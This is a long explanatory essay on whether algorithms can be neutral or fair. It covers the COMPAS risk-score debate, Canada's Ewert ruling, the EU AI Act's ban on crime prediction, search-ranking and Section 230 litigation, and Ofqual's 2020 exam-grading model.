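| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People who reoffend | 500 | 400 |
| Reoffenders rated higher risk | 300 | 240 |
| Non-reoffenders rated higher risk | 200 | 160 |
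| All non-reoffenders | 500 | 600 |
| False positive rate | 0.40 | 0.27 |

The score meets Northpointe's standard of fairness and catches the same share of reoffenders in each group. Yet a person who will not reoffend has a 40% chance of a higher-risk rating in the first group and a 27% chance in the second. This gap follows from the groups' different reoffending rates and can arise without malice or carelessness.

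Closing the gap in false positive rates would open another gap between the groups. If the score flagged only 200 of the 500 reoffenders in the first group, with the same PPV, it would wrongly flag 133 people and the false positive rate would fall to 0.27. It would then miss 60% of reoffenders in the first group and 40% in the second. Alternatively, wrongly flagging another 80 people in the second group would equalise the false positive rates at 0.40, but it would help nobody. A higher-risk rating would then mean a 60% chance of reoffending in the first group and 50% in the second.

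Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved more generally that no score can satisfy both kinds of fairness unless the groups have equal base rates or the predictions are perfect (summarised in Barabas et al.). Richard Berk and colleagues then distinguished six kinds of fairness, several of which conflict with each other and with accuracy.

The formula does not justify the whole gap in false positive rates in Broward County, because COMPAS also flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders than of white ones. If it had flagged 72% of white reoffenders, as it did of Black reoffenders, and the other figures had stayed the same, the false positive rate for white defendants would have been about 32% instead of 23%. The rate for Black defendants was 45%, so roughly two-fifths of the gap came from this difference in flagging reoffenders.

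### Choosing a measure of fairness

Northpointe's measure suits a judge who wants to know what a score means. If a 7 meant one thing for Black defendants and another for white ones, she would have to take race into account to interpret it. ProPublica's measure suits a defendant who will not reoffend and wants to know how likely the system is to treat him as a danger. Unlike Northpointe's, it also shows how the burden of mistakes falls on a community.

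The choice between the two measures depends on how bad it is to jail someone needlessly compared with releasing someone who reoffends, and on whether it matters that the needless jailing falls more on one race. Neither side made a statistical error in preferring its own measure. American law also limits the options, because equalising the false positive rates would probably require a higher cut-off for Black defendants, which is disparate treatment, like the invented employer's lower cut-off for women.

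A researcher can still use statistics to show what is lost with each choice, or to find a score that makes fewer mistakes in both groups and so does better on either measure. But the county could not have determined from further analysis of the Broward data which kind of equality it owed its defendants. Equivant treats one answer to this question as correct when it says on its web page that researchers have "debunked" the claims of racial bias.

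COMPAS did not pass even its maker's test for every group. Among people rated high risk in Broward County, 47.5% of women reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men, so the same rating overstated women's risk of reoffending. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but the county did not use it.

### Arrests are not offences

Both sides measured reoffending by new arrests. Many crimes never lead to an arrest, and the police sometimes arrest innocent people.

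Two hypothetical neighbourhoods each have 1,000 people on supervision, of whom 400 commit another offence. Police patrol the first more heavily and arrest 300 of the 400 there, compared with 200 in the second. A model fitted to these records would put the risk at 30% in the first neighbourhood and 20% in the second, although people offend equally in both. Checking the model against later arrests would not reveal the problem, because the forecasts would match those arrests. If the scores then drew more police to the first neighbourhood, Harcourt's ratchet would make the problem worse.

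This weakens Northpointe's defence, because the claim that the same score means the same risk becomes a claim that it means the same chance of arrest. It also weakens ProPublica's figures, since some people ProPublica counted as wrongly rated may have offended without being caught. How much this matters probably depends on the crime, because police discretion influences arrests for drug possession more than arrests for murder.

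Using convictions instead of arrests helps somewhat, because a prosecutor has to obtain a guilty plea or prove the case. But convictions also depend on whom the police arrest, and on who can afford a good lawyer or feels pressure to plead guilty.

### Ewert and the duty to check

Canada's prison service used five psychological and statistical tools to estimate, among other things, how likely a prisoner was to commit another violent or sexual offence. The scores could affect a prisoner's security level and chances of parole. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving two life sentences, argued that nobody had shown that these tools worked for Indigenous prisoners. Developers had built and tested them mostly on non-Indigenous people.

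In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada ruled for Ewert under the statute that governs the prison service. The statute requires the service to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that information it uses about an offender is as accurate as possible. The majority rejected the government's argument that this duty covered the facts in a prisoner's file but not the scores that staff derive from them. The prison service had known of concerns about the scoring tools since 2000 and had kept using them without researching whether the concerns were justified.

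Ewert established that an agency relying on a score has to investigate a credible doubt about it. Applying the same test to everyone was not a defence, because the question was whether it worked equally well for everyone. Ewert did not prove the tools were biased, and the court did not say they were. His constitutional claims failed, and he won a declaration rather than an order banning the tools.

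Similarly, nobody had validated COMPAS on Wisconsin's own population. The Wisconsin justices responded by telling judges about this gap. The Canadian ruling made the prison service responsible for doing the research, since it had the data and the money. That remedy is more useful, though it relies on the agency to follow through.

### Reformers and judges who turned away

The Pretrial Justice Institute, an American organisation that campaigned against cash bail, promoted risk scores for years as a fairer way to decide who waits for trial in jail. In February 2020 it withdrew its support. Its leaders had accepted a version of the accuracy claim, but they concluded that the tools use data that reflect racism in policing and the courts, and that better statistical methods would not solve this.

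Evidence on pretrial risk scores was mixed. *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023) describes research on Kentucky, where judges overrode a pretrial score's lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants. Racial disparities in release grew without an increase in the number of releases. New Jersey largely replaced cash bail in 2017 with a system that includes the Public Safety Assessment, and its pretrial jail population fell sharply. But the score may explain little of that decline, because New Jersey also changed its law on who could be detained, which a state could do without adopting a score.

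Pennsylvania kept its risk score despite criticism, but the score had almost no effect. A 2010 law required the state's sentencing commission to develop it. Between 2017 and 2019 the commission received more than 100 public statements, most of them hostile, and it removed the most controversial features one at a time. It switched from predicting arrest to predicting conviction, partly because critics pointed to racial profiling by police. It also stopped showing judges the score.

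The tool that courts began using in July 2020 adds up points, to a maximum of 18, for age, sex, past convictions and a few other facts. People under 21 get five points for age, and people over 49 get none. If the total is low or high, the judge sees "Additional Information", a suggestion to order a fuller report on the defendant. Otherwise the judge sees "NA".

Pruss interviewed 15 judges, along with probation officers and commission staff, and found that judges overwhelmingly ignored the tool. They called it "useless", "boring" and "a non-thing". She attributes this mainly to organisational factors rather than distrust of algorithms. Counties had their own habits about ordering reports, the commission's concessions had left judges little to use, and judges were poorly informed about the tool. Even keen supporters of risk scores disliked this one. Only 17% of the judges she approached took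 part, but the commission's own analysis also found no effect on sentencing.

The commission had a mandate from the legislature, a published formula and an outside review by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University. A Wisconsin judge cited COMPAS when sending a man to prison, even though its formula was secret and it had not been validated in Wisconsin. The comparison suggests that openness lets people criticise a score but doesn't make them more willing to use it.

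### The EU's ban on predicting crime from profiling

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned the sale or use of AI systems to assess the risk that a person will commit a crime, if the assessment rests solely on profiling or on the person's personality traits and characteristics. The Act's preamble lists nationality, place of birth, number of children, level of debt and type of car as examples of such characteristics. It ties the ban to the presumption of innocence, under which the authorities should judge people on what they have actually done.

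The ban does not cover a system that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment is already based on "objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity". For example, a detective who already has fingerprints and a witness can use software to help judge whether a suspect took part.

"Objective" has a different meaning in the Act than in equivant's marketing. The company calls the output objective because the inputs are facts and a computer combines them. Under the Act, a true fact about a person's debts or birthplace is not enough, because it has no direct link to a crime. Accusing someone on that basis alone is prohibited, however accurately such facts predict offending. Massachusetts similarly prohibited the use of race in life insurance without disputing the death rates.

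The word "solely" narrows the ban. A score that relies heavily on past convictions, as COMPAS does, could probably fall outside it, and so could one that an official weighs against other evidence. Police tools that estimate the risk of reoffending without relying solely on profiling are instead on the Act's high-risk list and must meet requirements on data quality, documentation and human oversight. These rules apply only to tools that count as AI, and whether a simple points table like Burgess's counts is open to dispute.

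### Practice in Britain and the United States

The EU ban does not bind Britain. In England and Wales, prison and probation staff use the Offender Assessment System (OASys), which combines their own assessment with statistical scores for reoffending, and the Ministry of Justice planned to start replacing it nationally in 2026. Until 2020, police in Durham also used a machine-learning tool called HART to help decide which suspects they could offer a rehabilitation programme instead of prosecution. An early version used part of the suspect's postcode.

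In April 2025 the civil liberties group Statewatch published documents about a Ministry of Justice project that used police and probation data to look for people likely to kill. Officials first called it the "homicide prediction project" and later "sharing data to improve risk assessment". The ministry said the work was only research. The second name makes the project sound like routine administration, and saying that a formula uses a familiar method has roughly the same effect.

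Despite criticism, agencies in all 50 states and the District of Columbia still use risk assessment tools at some stage between arrest and the end of supervision (Stein, Pranschke and Pasternack, *Using Risk/Needs Assessments in Reentry Services*, 2023). Some states now check them more closely. A 2024 Nebraska law required the study that became Welch's *Risk Assessments in Nebraska’s Criminal Justice Agencies* (2025). Hamilton and Ursino tested the LS/CMI, a competitor of COMPAS, on people on probation in Minnesota (*Validating the Minnesota Level of Supervision/Case Management Inventory (LS/CMI)*). They found that it consistently overstated risk, showed bias across demographic groups and varied a good deal with how each county used it. They recommended recalibrating it and considering a locally developed tool.

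Agencies also have more advice on what to ask before they adopt a tool. In September 2026 a task force published the Council on Criminal Justice's *Critical Case Studies*, which works through three hypothetical decisions about using AI in the justice system.

California's court system amended a software contract with Northpointe's successor, equivant, in October 2025 (California Courts, *Master Agreement MA-202002 Amendment Number 2*, 2025). Equivant also sells a shorter revision of COMPAS, its best-known product. It advertises this version, COMPAS-R, as a "point-additive, transparent approach to assessment scoring".

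## Search rankings and social media feeds

Equivant tells everyone that its scores are objective, whereas Google told the public that its search rankings were objective and told judges that they were subjective. Social media companies later argued in court that their algorithms treat all content alike, which helped protect them from lawsuits over what their users post. More recently, they have often argued nearly the opposite, that ranking posts is editorial work, and one federal appeals court has used this argument against them.

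### PageRank in public and in court

PageRank, the formula on which Larry Page and Sergey Brin built Google, scores a web page by the links that point to it. In simplified form, every page starts with one point and splits a fixed fraction of its score equally among the pages it links to. A link from a high-scoring page therefore counts for more. Brin and Page usually set the fraction at 0.85.

Suppose four obscure pages each link only to page A. Four others each link only to a directory, which links only to page B. Nobody links to any of the obscure pages, so each scores 1. If each page passes on 0.85 of its score, A scores 1 + 4 × 0.85 = 4.4. The directory also scores 4.4, so B scores 1 + 0.85 × 4.4 = 4.74 and ranks above A. If the fraction is 0.5, A scores 3 and B scores 2.5, so A ranks higher. The links are the same in both cases, so counting them can't show which fraction is right. Somebody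 has to decide how much a page should benefit from links further back in the chain.

Google's public descriptions did not mention such decisions. *Technology Overview*, a page on its corporate website, said that PageRank "performs an objective measurement of the importance of web pages", with no human involvement. An earlier page, *Our Search*, archived in December 2002, called a Google search "easy, honest and objective". At the time, Google was defending a lawsuit over a score it had deliberately lowered.

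Search King placed advertisers' links on highly ranked websites, which could raise the advertisers' own PageRank scores. Google cut Search King's score, saying that this trade undermined the integrity of the system, and Search King sued for interference with its contracts. According to Samson's *Search King, Inc. v. Google Technology, Inc*, Google conceded that its normal algorithm would have given a higher score. But in January 2003 a federal court in Oklahoma refused an injunction, reasoning that a PageRank is an opinion, "inherently subjective in nature", and that the First Amendment protects opinions nobody can prove false. Google had already restored the score, according to Pinsent Masons' *Google wins search rankings case*, but Search King continued "as a matter of principle" and lost the case that May.

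Search King's lawyer pointed out that PageRank was patented as an invention and asked how anyone could "invent" an opinion. *No Injunction for SearchKing* (2003), a comment from CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, replied that a person can reach an opinion by an objective procedure. That seems right for ordinary PageRank scores, because the formula expresses Google's view of what makes a page important and a computer applies it mechanically. But Google had departed from the procedure to lower Search King's score, so the reply hardly applies to the score in dispute.

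In 2006 KinderStart, a website for parents of young children, sued Google after losing most of its traffic. Its complaint, summarised in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Kinderstart.com LLC v. Google, Inc* (2006), quoted Google's public promise of no human involvement. Google (2006) answered in a filing that a PageRank "reflects Google's opinion" about a site's importance. The judge wrote, in a passage quoted by Search Engine Watch, that if Google presented a score as the algorithm's unmodified output but had changed it by hand, the statement might be provably false. KinderStart did not prove this, and the judge dismissed its case in 2007.

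*Speech Engines* (Grimmelmann, 2014) collects more of these contradictions. Google's chairman, Eric Schmidt, told a Senate committee in 2011 that "search is subjective". A year later, Bettina Wulff, the wife of a former German president, sued Google over search suggestions that linked her name with prostitution. The company attributed the suggestions to "several objective factors".

Calling a search engine an editor helps against one kind of lawsuit, and calling it a neutral conduit helps against another. An editor has a free-speech right to rank a rival's site low, but may be liable for defamation. A neutral conduit isn't liable for the words it carries, but a regulator can require it to treat every site fairly. Grimmelmann proposed treating a search engine as the user's adviser instead. The company running it could hold any opinion about which page is best, but would be acting dishonestly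 if it showed users one page while knowing that most of them would prefer another.

### Section 230 and "neutral tools"

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 gives online services much of a conduit's immunity even when they act like editors. A year earlier, a New York court had held the online service Prodigy liable for a user's defamatory post, treating it as a publisher because it had screened some posts for offensive content. A service that screened nothing would have been safer. Congress reversed this result by providing that no service "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. It also protected services that remove objectionable material in good faith. Services did not have to be neutral to receive the immunity, and Congress wanted them to be free to choose what they carried.

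The idea of neutrality arose from the need to define "development" of content. A service has no immunity for content it is even partly responsible for creating or developing. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, had to decide how much help counts as development.

Roommates.com matched people who had rooms with people who wanted them. It required users to state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they would bring children, and it used their answers to filter the listings each person could see. Fair housing groups sued for discrimination. The court held that Section 230 did not protect the questions or the filter, because the site had contributed materially to the alleged illegality. The site kept its immunity for an open comment box, where users could write whatever they liked. The court said a general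 search engine would also be immune if someone used it to look for a "white roommate", because it would only be providing "neutral tools". Roommates.com won the case in 2012, when the same court decided that fair housing law doesn't cover the choice of a roommate.

The court used "neutral" in a narrow sense. Roommates.com asked everyone the same questions and applied the same filter to the answers, so it could truthfully have claimed to treat all users by the same rule. It still lost its immunity, because it had built the filter around traits that the law allegedly forbade it to use. A search engine that strongly favoured celebrity gossip would pass this test, because favouring gossip is legal.

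### Recommending Hamas and ISIS

In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), victims of Hamas attacks in Israel and their families argued that Facebook's algorithms had delivered Hamas's posts to the people most likely to welcome them. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, ruled for Facebook. It reasoned that the algorithms matched posts to users by objective factors that applied to any content, whether about "soccer, Picasso, or plumbers", and that publishers have always arranged other people's material without becoming its authors. Only the first argument depends on the algorithm treating all content alike, since the second would hold even if Facebook had favored some subjects over others.

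Chief Judge Robert Katzmann dissented in part. He argued that when Facebook suggests a friend, a group or a post, it sends its own message that it thinks the user will like the suggestion, and it also creates connections between people. His argument is strongest for friend suggestions, because a court could blame Facebook for introducing two extremists without treating it as the publisher of anything they wrote. It is weaker for recommended posts, because their harm usually depends on their content.

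The Supreme Court took up two similar cases in 2023. In one, about ISIS videos on YouTube, it declined to decide what Section 230 covers. The other, *Twitter v. Taamneh*, concerned an ISIS gunman's attack on an Istanbul nightclub. A victim's family said that Twitter, Facebook and Google had aided the group. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for a unanimous court that the companies' recommendation algorithms "appear agnostic as to the nature of the content", because they matched any content with any user likely to view it. He concluded that this passive assistance did not amount to aiding the attack.

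Treating all content alike is a good defense against an accusation of aiding terrorists, since a company that handles ISIS videos exactly as it handles cooking videos gives ISIS no special help, but it is a poor defense against an accusation of careless design. The designers of a feed that shows people whatever holds their attention longest can foresee that it will show some people a great deal of violence, even though it applies the same rule to every video.

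### Curation as the platform's own speech

Florida and Texas passed laws in 2021 that limited how large platforms could remove or demote users' posts. The platforms' trade associations challenged the laws on free-speech grounds, arguing that a feed reflects editorial judgement. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court largely agreed. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that choosing and arranging other people's speech "is expressive activity of its own". xAI later brought a free-speech claim against Colorado's AI law.

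The court did not rule on feeds that respond "solely to how users act online" and apply no content standards of their own. Such feeds are close to the agnostic algorithm of *Taamneh*. A company that persuades a court that its feed is perfectly neutral may therefore weaken its claim that the feed is speech.

Eight weeks after *Moody*, the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, relied on that decision to rule against a platform. TikTok's "For You" page had shown ten-year-old Nylah Anderson a video of the "Blackout Challenge", which dares viewers to choke themselves until they pass out, and she died trying it. In *Anderson v. TikTok*, Judge Patty Shwartz reasoned that if curation is a platform's own speech under the First Amendment, it is also the platform's own speech under Section 230, which protects only speech by others. Insurance Journal (2024) reported that she acknowledged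 departing from earlier rulings, including some by her own court. The court might have ruled differently if Nylah had searched for the video.

Calvert (2026), in *The First Amendment, Algorithms, and Section 230*, objects that collecting other people's posts into a feed may be expressive without making each post the platform's own speech. This is a more convincing reading of the statute than Shwartz's. Congress wrote Section 230 in response to a case about a service that had been selective about what it carried, and the law wouldn't protect that service if selection forfeited immunity. The Third Circuit's result is still appealing, because TikTok was responsible for showing the video to a ten-year-old who hadn't asked for it, even though a stranger made it.

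### The rulings of 2025 and 2026

Most courts have not followed *Anderson*. In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), a case over the murder of nine Black worshippers at a church in Charleston, the Fourth Circuit held that Section 230 protected Facebook's ranking of racist posts. It compared the ranking to a newspaper editor choosing which stories go on the front page. This argument doesn't depend on the algorithm being neutral, since editors also favor some stories over others.

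New York's Appellate Division, Fourth Department, followed that ruling in *Patterson v Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), a case about the racist murder of ten Black people at a Buffalo supermarket in 2022. The families argued that platforms had designed a defective product that addicted the gunman and fed him racist and violent posts. The majority held that Section 230 barred the claims. It added that if *Anderson* were right and the recommendations were the platforms' own speech, the First Amendment would protect them instead, which the judges called a "Heads I Win, Tails You Lose" proposition for the platforms.

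The families had tried to show that the algorithms were not neutral by alleging that the companies chose posts to keep the gunman online. This allegation counted against them, because the court reasoned that such feeds did not respond "solely" to the gunman's behaviour. The feeds therefore fell outside the category that *Moody* had left open and qualified as protected expression.

The majority also warned that *Anderson* would make platforms liable for every defamatory post. This slightly overstates the effect, because a plaintiff would still have to prove defamation, and *Anderson* concerned only content that a platform recommends. But platforms rank nearly everything they show, so the exception could remove most of the immunity.

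The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, proposed a compromise in *Patterson v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), its brief to New York's highest court. Platforms would keep their immunity for recommendations unless they contributed to the illegality in some way beyond amplifying speech. Under this rule, which resembles the *Roommates.com* test, companies could still be held liable for harmful design decisions that are separable from publishing.

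New York's highest court did not decide the question for the main defendants. It dismissed the claims on 23 November 2026 by four votes to three (Peltz, 2026, *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting*). *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting* (Goldman, 2026) explains that Meta, Google and Reddit won on causation. The majority held that the gunman's decision to kill was so extraordinary that it broke the causal chain between the platforms' design and the deaths. It limited this holding to cases where addictive features harmed the user and the user then harmed others. Judge Caitlin Halligan, who supplied the fourth vote, agreed with the dissenters that the families had properly alleged that the products were addictive. A young user who sued over their own addiction might well get further.

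In April 2026 the Ninth Circuit held in *Doe v. Meta* that Section 230 barred claims over Facebook's algorithms, but two of the judges wanted to narrow the law. According to *Section 230 is starting to show its cracks* (Forster, Parker and colleagues, 2026), Judge Marsha Berzon would have limited "publisher" to traditional tasks such as deciding whether to publish, withdraw or alter content, if precedent had allowed it. That definition would not cover recommending content.

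In August the same court ruled that Meta could not immediately appeal a trial judge's decision to deny it immunity. Stanciuc reports in *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered* (2026) that about 2,400 lawsuits over social media addiction could proceed as a result. Cope argues in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (2026) that smaller services will suffer too, because they will have to pay for long lawsuits they would eventually win. That month a federal judge in San Jose also refused to block a California law that restricts personalised feeds for children. Masnick condemns that ruling in *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) for protecting a platform's decision to block a post but not its decision to recommend one.

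For now, the leading view is still that Section 230 covers recommendations. The Second, Fourth and Ninth Circuits have adopted this view, and the Third has rejected it. But the main argument for it used to be that recommendation algorithms are neutral tools, and is now that recommending content is an editorial choice. Plaintiffs also increasingly avoid the issue by suing over addictive design.

Chatbots are harder to fit under Section 230 because they generate answers instead of passing on other people's posts. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother blamed a chatbot for her 14-year-old son's suicide. The company relied on the First Amendment, not Section 230. A federal judge in Florida declined to hold, at that early stage, that the chatbot's output was speech, and let most of the claims proceed. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe Not the Posts* describes two California cases, the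 later from March 2026, in which a federal court held that Meta might lose its immunity if its AI tools had altered advertisements enough, which the court treated as a question of fact. These are early rulings by trial courts, but they suggest that companies will find it harder to disclaim responsibility for text generated by their models than for posts the models only ranked.

### Whether a ranking could be neutral

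In *Algorithmic neutrality* (2023), the philosopher Milo Phillips-Brown defines a system's neutrality in terms of its aim. A search engine aims to give relevant results, so it is neutral only if no value other than relevance affects its rankings. He argues that no search engine can meet this standard, because relevance has several dimensions and nothing in the idea of relevance determines how to weigh them.

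His example is a search for "hurricane". One page explains in detail how hurricanes form and discusses Hurricane Hortense, which few people remember. Another is brief but covers Hurricane Katrina. The table adds a third page and gives each page invented scores out of ten for its detail and the prominence of its subject.

| Page | Detail | Prominence | Total if detail counts for 70% | Total if prominence counts for 70% |
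| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long page with Hortense | 8 | 3 | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| Short page on Katrina | 4 | 9 | 5.5 | 7.5 |
| Page that mentions hurricanes once | 1 | 2 | 1.3 | 1.7 |

The third page comes last under any weighting, so a search engine could put it there based on relevance alone. If the engine put that page first because its owner had paid, money would override relevance. The order of the other two pages depends on the weights, which the engine has to get from something other than relevance. Phillips-Brown says that other values then "supplement" relevance. This is unavoidable, even for an engine that never lets other values override relevance.

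The searcher's purpose sometimes determines the weights. A student writing about storm formation needs detail, but a child who is simply curious about hurricanes has no purpose precise enough to choose between the pages. Picking at random doesn't help either, because someone still has to decide what to be neutral between. Suppose a newspaper has room to interview one of six candidates, two Democrats and four Republicans. If it draws a name from a hat, every candidate has an equal chance, but the Republicans together have twice the Democrats' chance of getting the interview. If it tosses a coin between the parties, each Democrat has twice the chance of each Republican.

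The argument depends on the claim that some pages can't be compared overall, which some philosophers dispute. But even if a perfect weighting existed for every search, the engine would have to estimate it from a few typed words, and its designers would have to decide which mistakes to risk.

A search engine can still have what Phillips-Brown calls local neutrality, which means keeping one kind of value, such as politics or its owner's profits, out of the ranking. Some complaints about bias make sense in these terms. In 2006 Google changed its algorithm, and Foundem, a British price-comparison site, fell from the top three results to somewhere in the 70s. The EU later fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service over competitors, including Foundem. Google could have avoided favouring its own service without finding a perfectly neutral formula.

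Local neutrality may not satisfy everyone who is ranked low. If a search engine weights prominence heavily, a little-known political party will rank low and stay little known, even if nobody at the company has considered its politics. The party can fairly object that another weighting would have been just as relevant, unless its pages are less relevant under every weighting.

The algorithms in *Taamneh* were neutral in this local sense, since they didn't favour any subject. But their owners had chosen to predict what each user was likely to view, when they could have predicted what users would later be glad to have seen. Phillips-Brown doesn't think departing from neutrality is wrong in itself. Blocking child abuse images from search results overrides relevance for some searchers, and is right. He wants critics to ask which values affect a ranking, and whether they should.

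## England's 2020 exam grades

In the summer of 2020, teachers in England ranked their pupils in every subject, and a statistical model turned the rankings into exam grades. The pandemic had closed schools to most children in March, two months before more than a million students were due to take GCSEs, usually at 16, or A levels, usually at 18. Universities make most offers conditional on particular A-level grades, so a student who falls one grade short can lose their place.

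Neither the government nor the exams regulator, Ofqual, had a plan for cancelling a whole exam season. Oldroyd (2025), in *Corporate Statement of Jenny Oldroyd on behalf of the Department for Education*, told the UK's Covid inquiry that officials gave ministers three options on 16 March: hold the exams on time, postpone them to September, or cancel them and adjust teachers' grades. Officials feared that September exams would hurt disadvantaged pupils after months of learning at home. But they warned that adjustment would probably lower teachers' predictions overall and could provoke "a high level of challenge". Ministers cancelled the exams two days later.

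On 31 March, the education secretary directed Ofqual to ensure, as far as possible, that "the distribution of grades follows a similar profile to that in previous years" (Williamson, 2020, *Letter from Secretary of State for Education to Sally Collier*). Students could appeal if someone had used the wrong data or misapplied the process, but not against their teachers' judgement. Anyone who felt they deserved a better grade could sit an exam once schools reopened.

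### How the model set a grade

Ofqual asked teachers for the grade each pupil would most likely have achieved and for the pupil's rank within the school in that subject. It trusted the ranks more, since a teacher who grades every pupil too generously can still rank them correctly. In the studies reviewed in its technical report, *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications*, teachers predicted about half of grades correctly, a third too high and a sixth too low. But their predictions correlated strongly with the results, with coefficients between 0.76 and 0.85.

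For A levels, the exam boards then worked through four main steps:

1. Past results: they calculated the share of the school's pupils who had reached each grade in the subject over the previous three years.
2. Prior attainment: they used a national table, which linked GCSE results to A-level grades, to predict results for the school's earlier pupils and for its 2020 pupils. They added the difference between the two predictions to the school's past results.
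3. Ranking: they gave the best grades to the highest-ranked pupils until they had used up the school's share of each grade.
4. National totals: they moved the grade boundaries for the whole country to bring each subject close to its predicted national results. This changed the grades of pupils near a boundary.

The first two steps amount to one formula:

P = c + r(q − p)

Here P is the predicted share of pupils at a given grade or better, and c is the school's past share. The shares that the national table predicts for the earlier pupils and the 2020 pupils are p and q. The proportion of pupils with GCSE records is r, using the lower of the two periods' figures. For grade B or better, if c is 50%, p is 40%, q is 44% and r is 0.9, then P is 53.6%.

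A school's past results are weak evidence about a class of three, so Ofqual made an exception for small classes. It measured size by the harmonic mean of the 2020 entry and the total entry in the earlier years, a kind of average that stays closer to the smaller number. Three pupils in 2020 and nine in the earlier years give 4.5. Below 5, pupils received their teachers' grades. Between 5 and 15, the exam boards blended the teachers' grades with the model's prediction, and above 15 they used the prediction alone. In a large class, therefore, teachers affected the results only through their ranking of pupils, not through the grades they submitted.

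Suppose a school enters 20 pupils for A-level biology. None of the 60 pupils it entered over the previous three years got an A*, the top grade. This year's class has the same mix of GCSE results as the earlier ones, so the second step changes nothing.

| Grade | School's share, 2017–2019 | Grades available in 2020 | Grades teachers submitted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A* | 0% | 0 | 2 |
| A | 10% | 2 | 4 |
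| B | 25% | 5 | 6 |
| C | 35% | 7 | 6 |
| D | 20% | 4 | 2 |
| E | 10% | 2 | 0 |

The pupil the teachers rank first gets an A because the school has no A* to award. She would get the same grade even if they had recommended an A* for all 20 pupils. She could get an A* only if the national boundary shifted far enough, which would have nothing to do with her own work.

Excellent GCSEs would not solve her problem either. In Ofqual's illustrative table, 36.1% of students in the top tenth by GCSE results got an A*, compared with 0.5% of those near the middle. If she replaces a middling pupil in the class, the school's predicted share of A*s rises by 1.8 percentage points, or just over a third of one A*. The boards can only award whole grades, so the third step still gives the school no A*s.

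The model also did not account for whether a school was improving. Ofqual had considered doing so but decided that trends were too unreliable, since only 0.8% of schools had beaten the national change in GCSE results in both 2015 and 2016. An email sent before results day and released under freedom of information law (John Dickens, Schools Week, 2021) objected that the method would penalise improving schools. It also warned that inequality would be "baked into the system", because pupils would be judged on their schools' past results.

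### Whose grades changed

Students received their A-level grades on 13 August. According to Ofqual, the model lowered 39.1% of the grades that teachers had submitted, or about 281,000 of 718,276. It raised 2.2% and left the rest unchanged. Most changes were by one grade, but about 25,000 grades fell by two or more.

| Share of A-level entries | 2019 exams | Teachers' grades, 2020 | Model's grades, 2020 |
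| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A* | 7.7% | 13.9% | 8.9% |
| A or above | 25.2% | 37.7% | 27.6% |
| B or above | 51.1% | 64.9% | 53.8% |
| C or above | 75.5% | 87.0% | 78.0% |

The results were still somewhat better than in 2019, largely because of the small-class rule. In Latin, 72% of schools had classes small enough to keep their teachers' grades, and the share of A grades or better was 19.7 percentage points above the national prediction. In psychology, only 8% of schools had classes that small, and the share was half a percentage point above the prediction.

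The share of grades at A or above rose by 4.7 percentage points at independent schools, 2.0 at comprehensives and 0.3 at sixth-form and further education colleges. Ofqual said such differences also occur in normal years. Small classes at independent schools probably explain much of this gap, although at grade C or above these schools gained no more than comprehensives. Ofqual had considered offsetting the generous grades in small classes by lowering grades in large ones, but rejected the idea as unfair to pupils in large classes. Those pupils still had to compete for university places with pupils from small classes who had kept their teachers' grades.

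Ofqual's equality analysis compared the gaps between groups with those of 2018 and 2019, and found no evidence that the process had introduced bias. The share of grades at C or above rose from 72.6% to 74.6% for the third of students from the most deprived neighbourhoods, and from 80.3% to 81.0% for the least deprived third. For students eligible for free school meals, the share of grades at A or above fell from 18.1% to 18.0%, while for other students it rose by about one percentage point. However, the eligible students' GCSE results had also been slightly weaker than those of the previous year's group.

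These findings are less reassuring than they look. A model that copies each school's past results will mostly reproduce past gaps between groups, so this one was likely to pass a test of whether those gaps had widened. Group averages also don't show how the model graded an outstanding pupil at a school that had never had one before.

### The case officials made

Ofqual relied mainly on the equal-rule claim. In April, Ofqual (2020) had told ministers that it was vital to find an approach that was "consistent, fair and maintains standards as far as is possible". It wrote in its technical report that the model "ensures fairness through equity of treatment". There was a good argument for some adjustment, because otherwise a pupil with generous teachers would get a higher grade than an equally able pupil with strict ones. But the model did not treat pupils equally either. A pupil in a class of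 four got the teacher's grade, while a pupil in a class of 20 got a grade that depended on the results of pupils in earlier years.

Ofqual also claimed that its model was accurate. When it tested the model on 2019 data, leaving out classes of fewer than ten, more than 90% of predictions were within one grade of the real result in 51 of 55 subjects. That is a wide margin, because a pupil can lose a university place over a single grade. The test also assumed that teachers would rank their pupils correctly, which nobody could check in 2020.

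Ofqual never said that the model was value-free. It discusses the trade-offs at length in its report and accepts that grading many students too low would do much more harm than grading them too high. That alone would have been a reason for leniency, but Williamson had directed Ofqual to keep grades in line with earlier years. Ofqual took some opportunities to be lenient and otherwise followed the direction.

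### The statisticians' offer

In the spring, the Royal Statistical Society, Britain's professional body for statisticians, had offered two fellows for Ofqual's technical advisory group, chosen for their expertise and their lack of ties to exam boards or regulators. Ofqual wanted them to sign a confidentiality agreement first, and Civil Service World's *A-Level algorithm row* reported that the offer lapsed because they would not. According to a later Civil Service World headline, the agreement was for five years.

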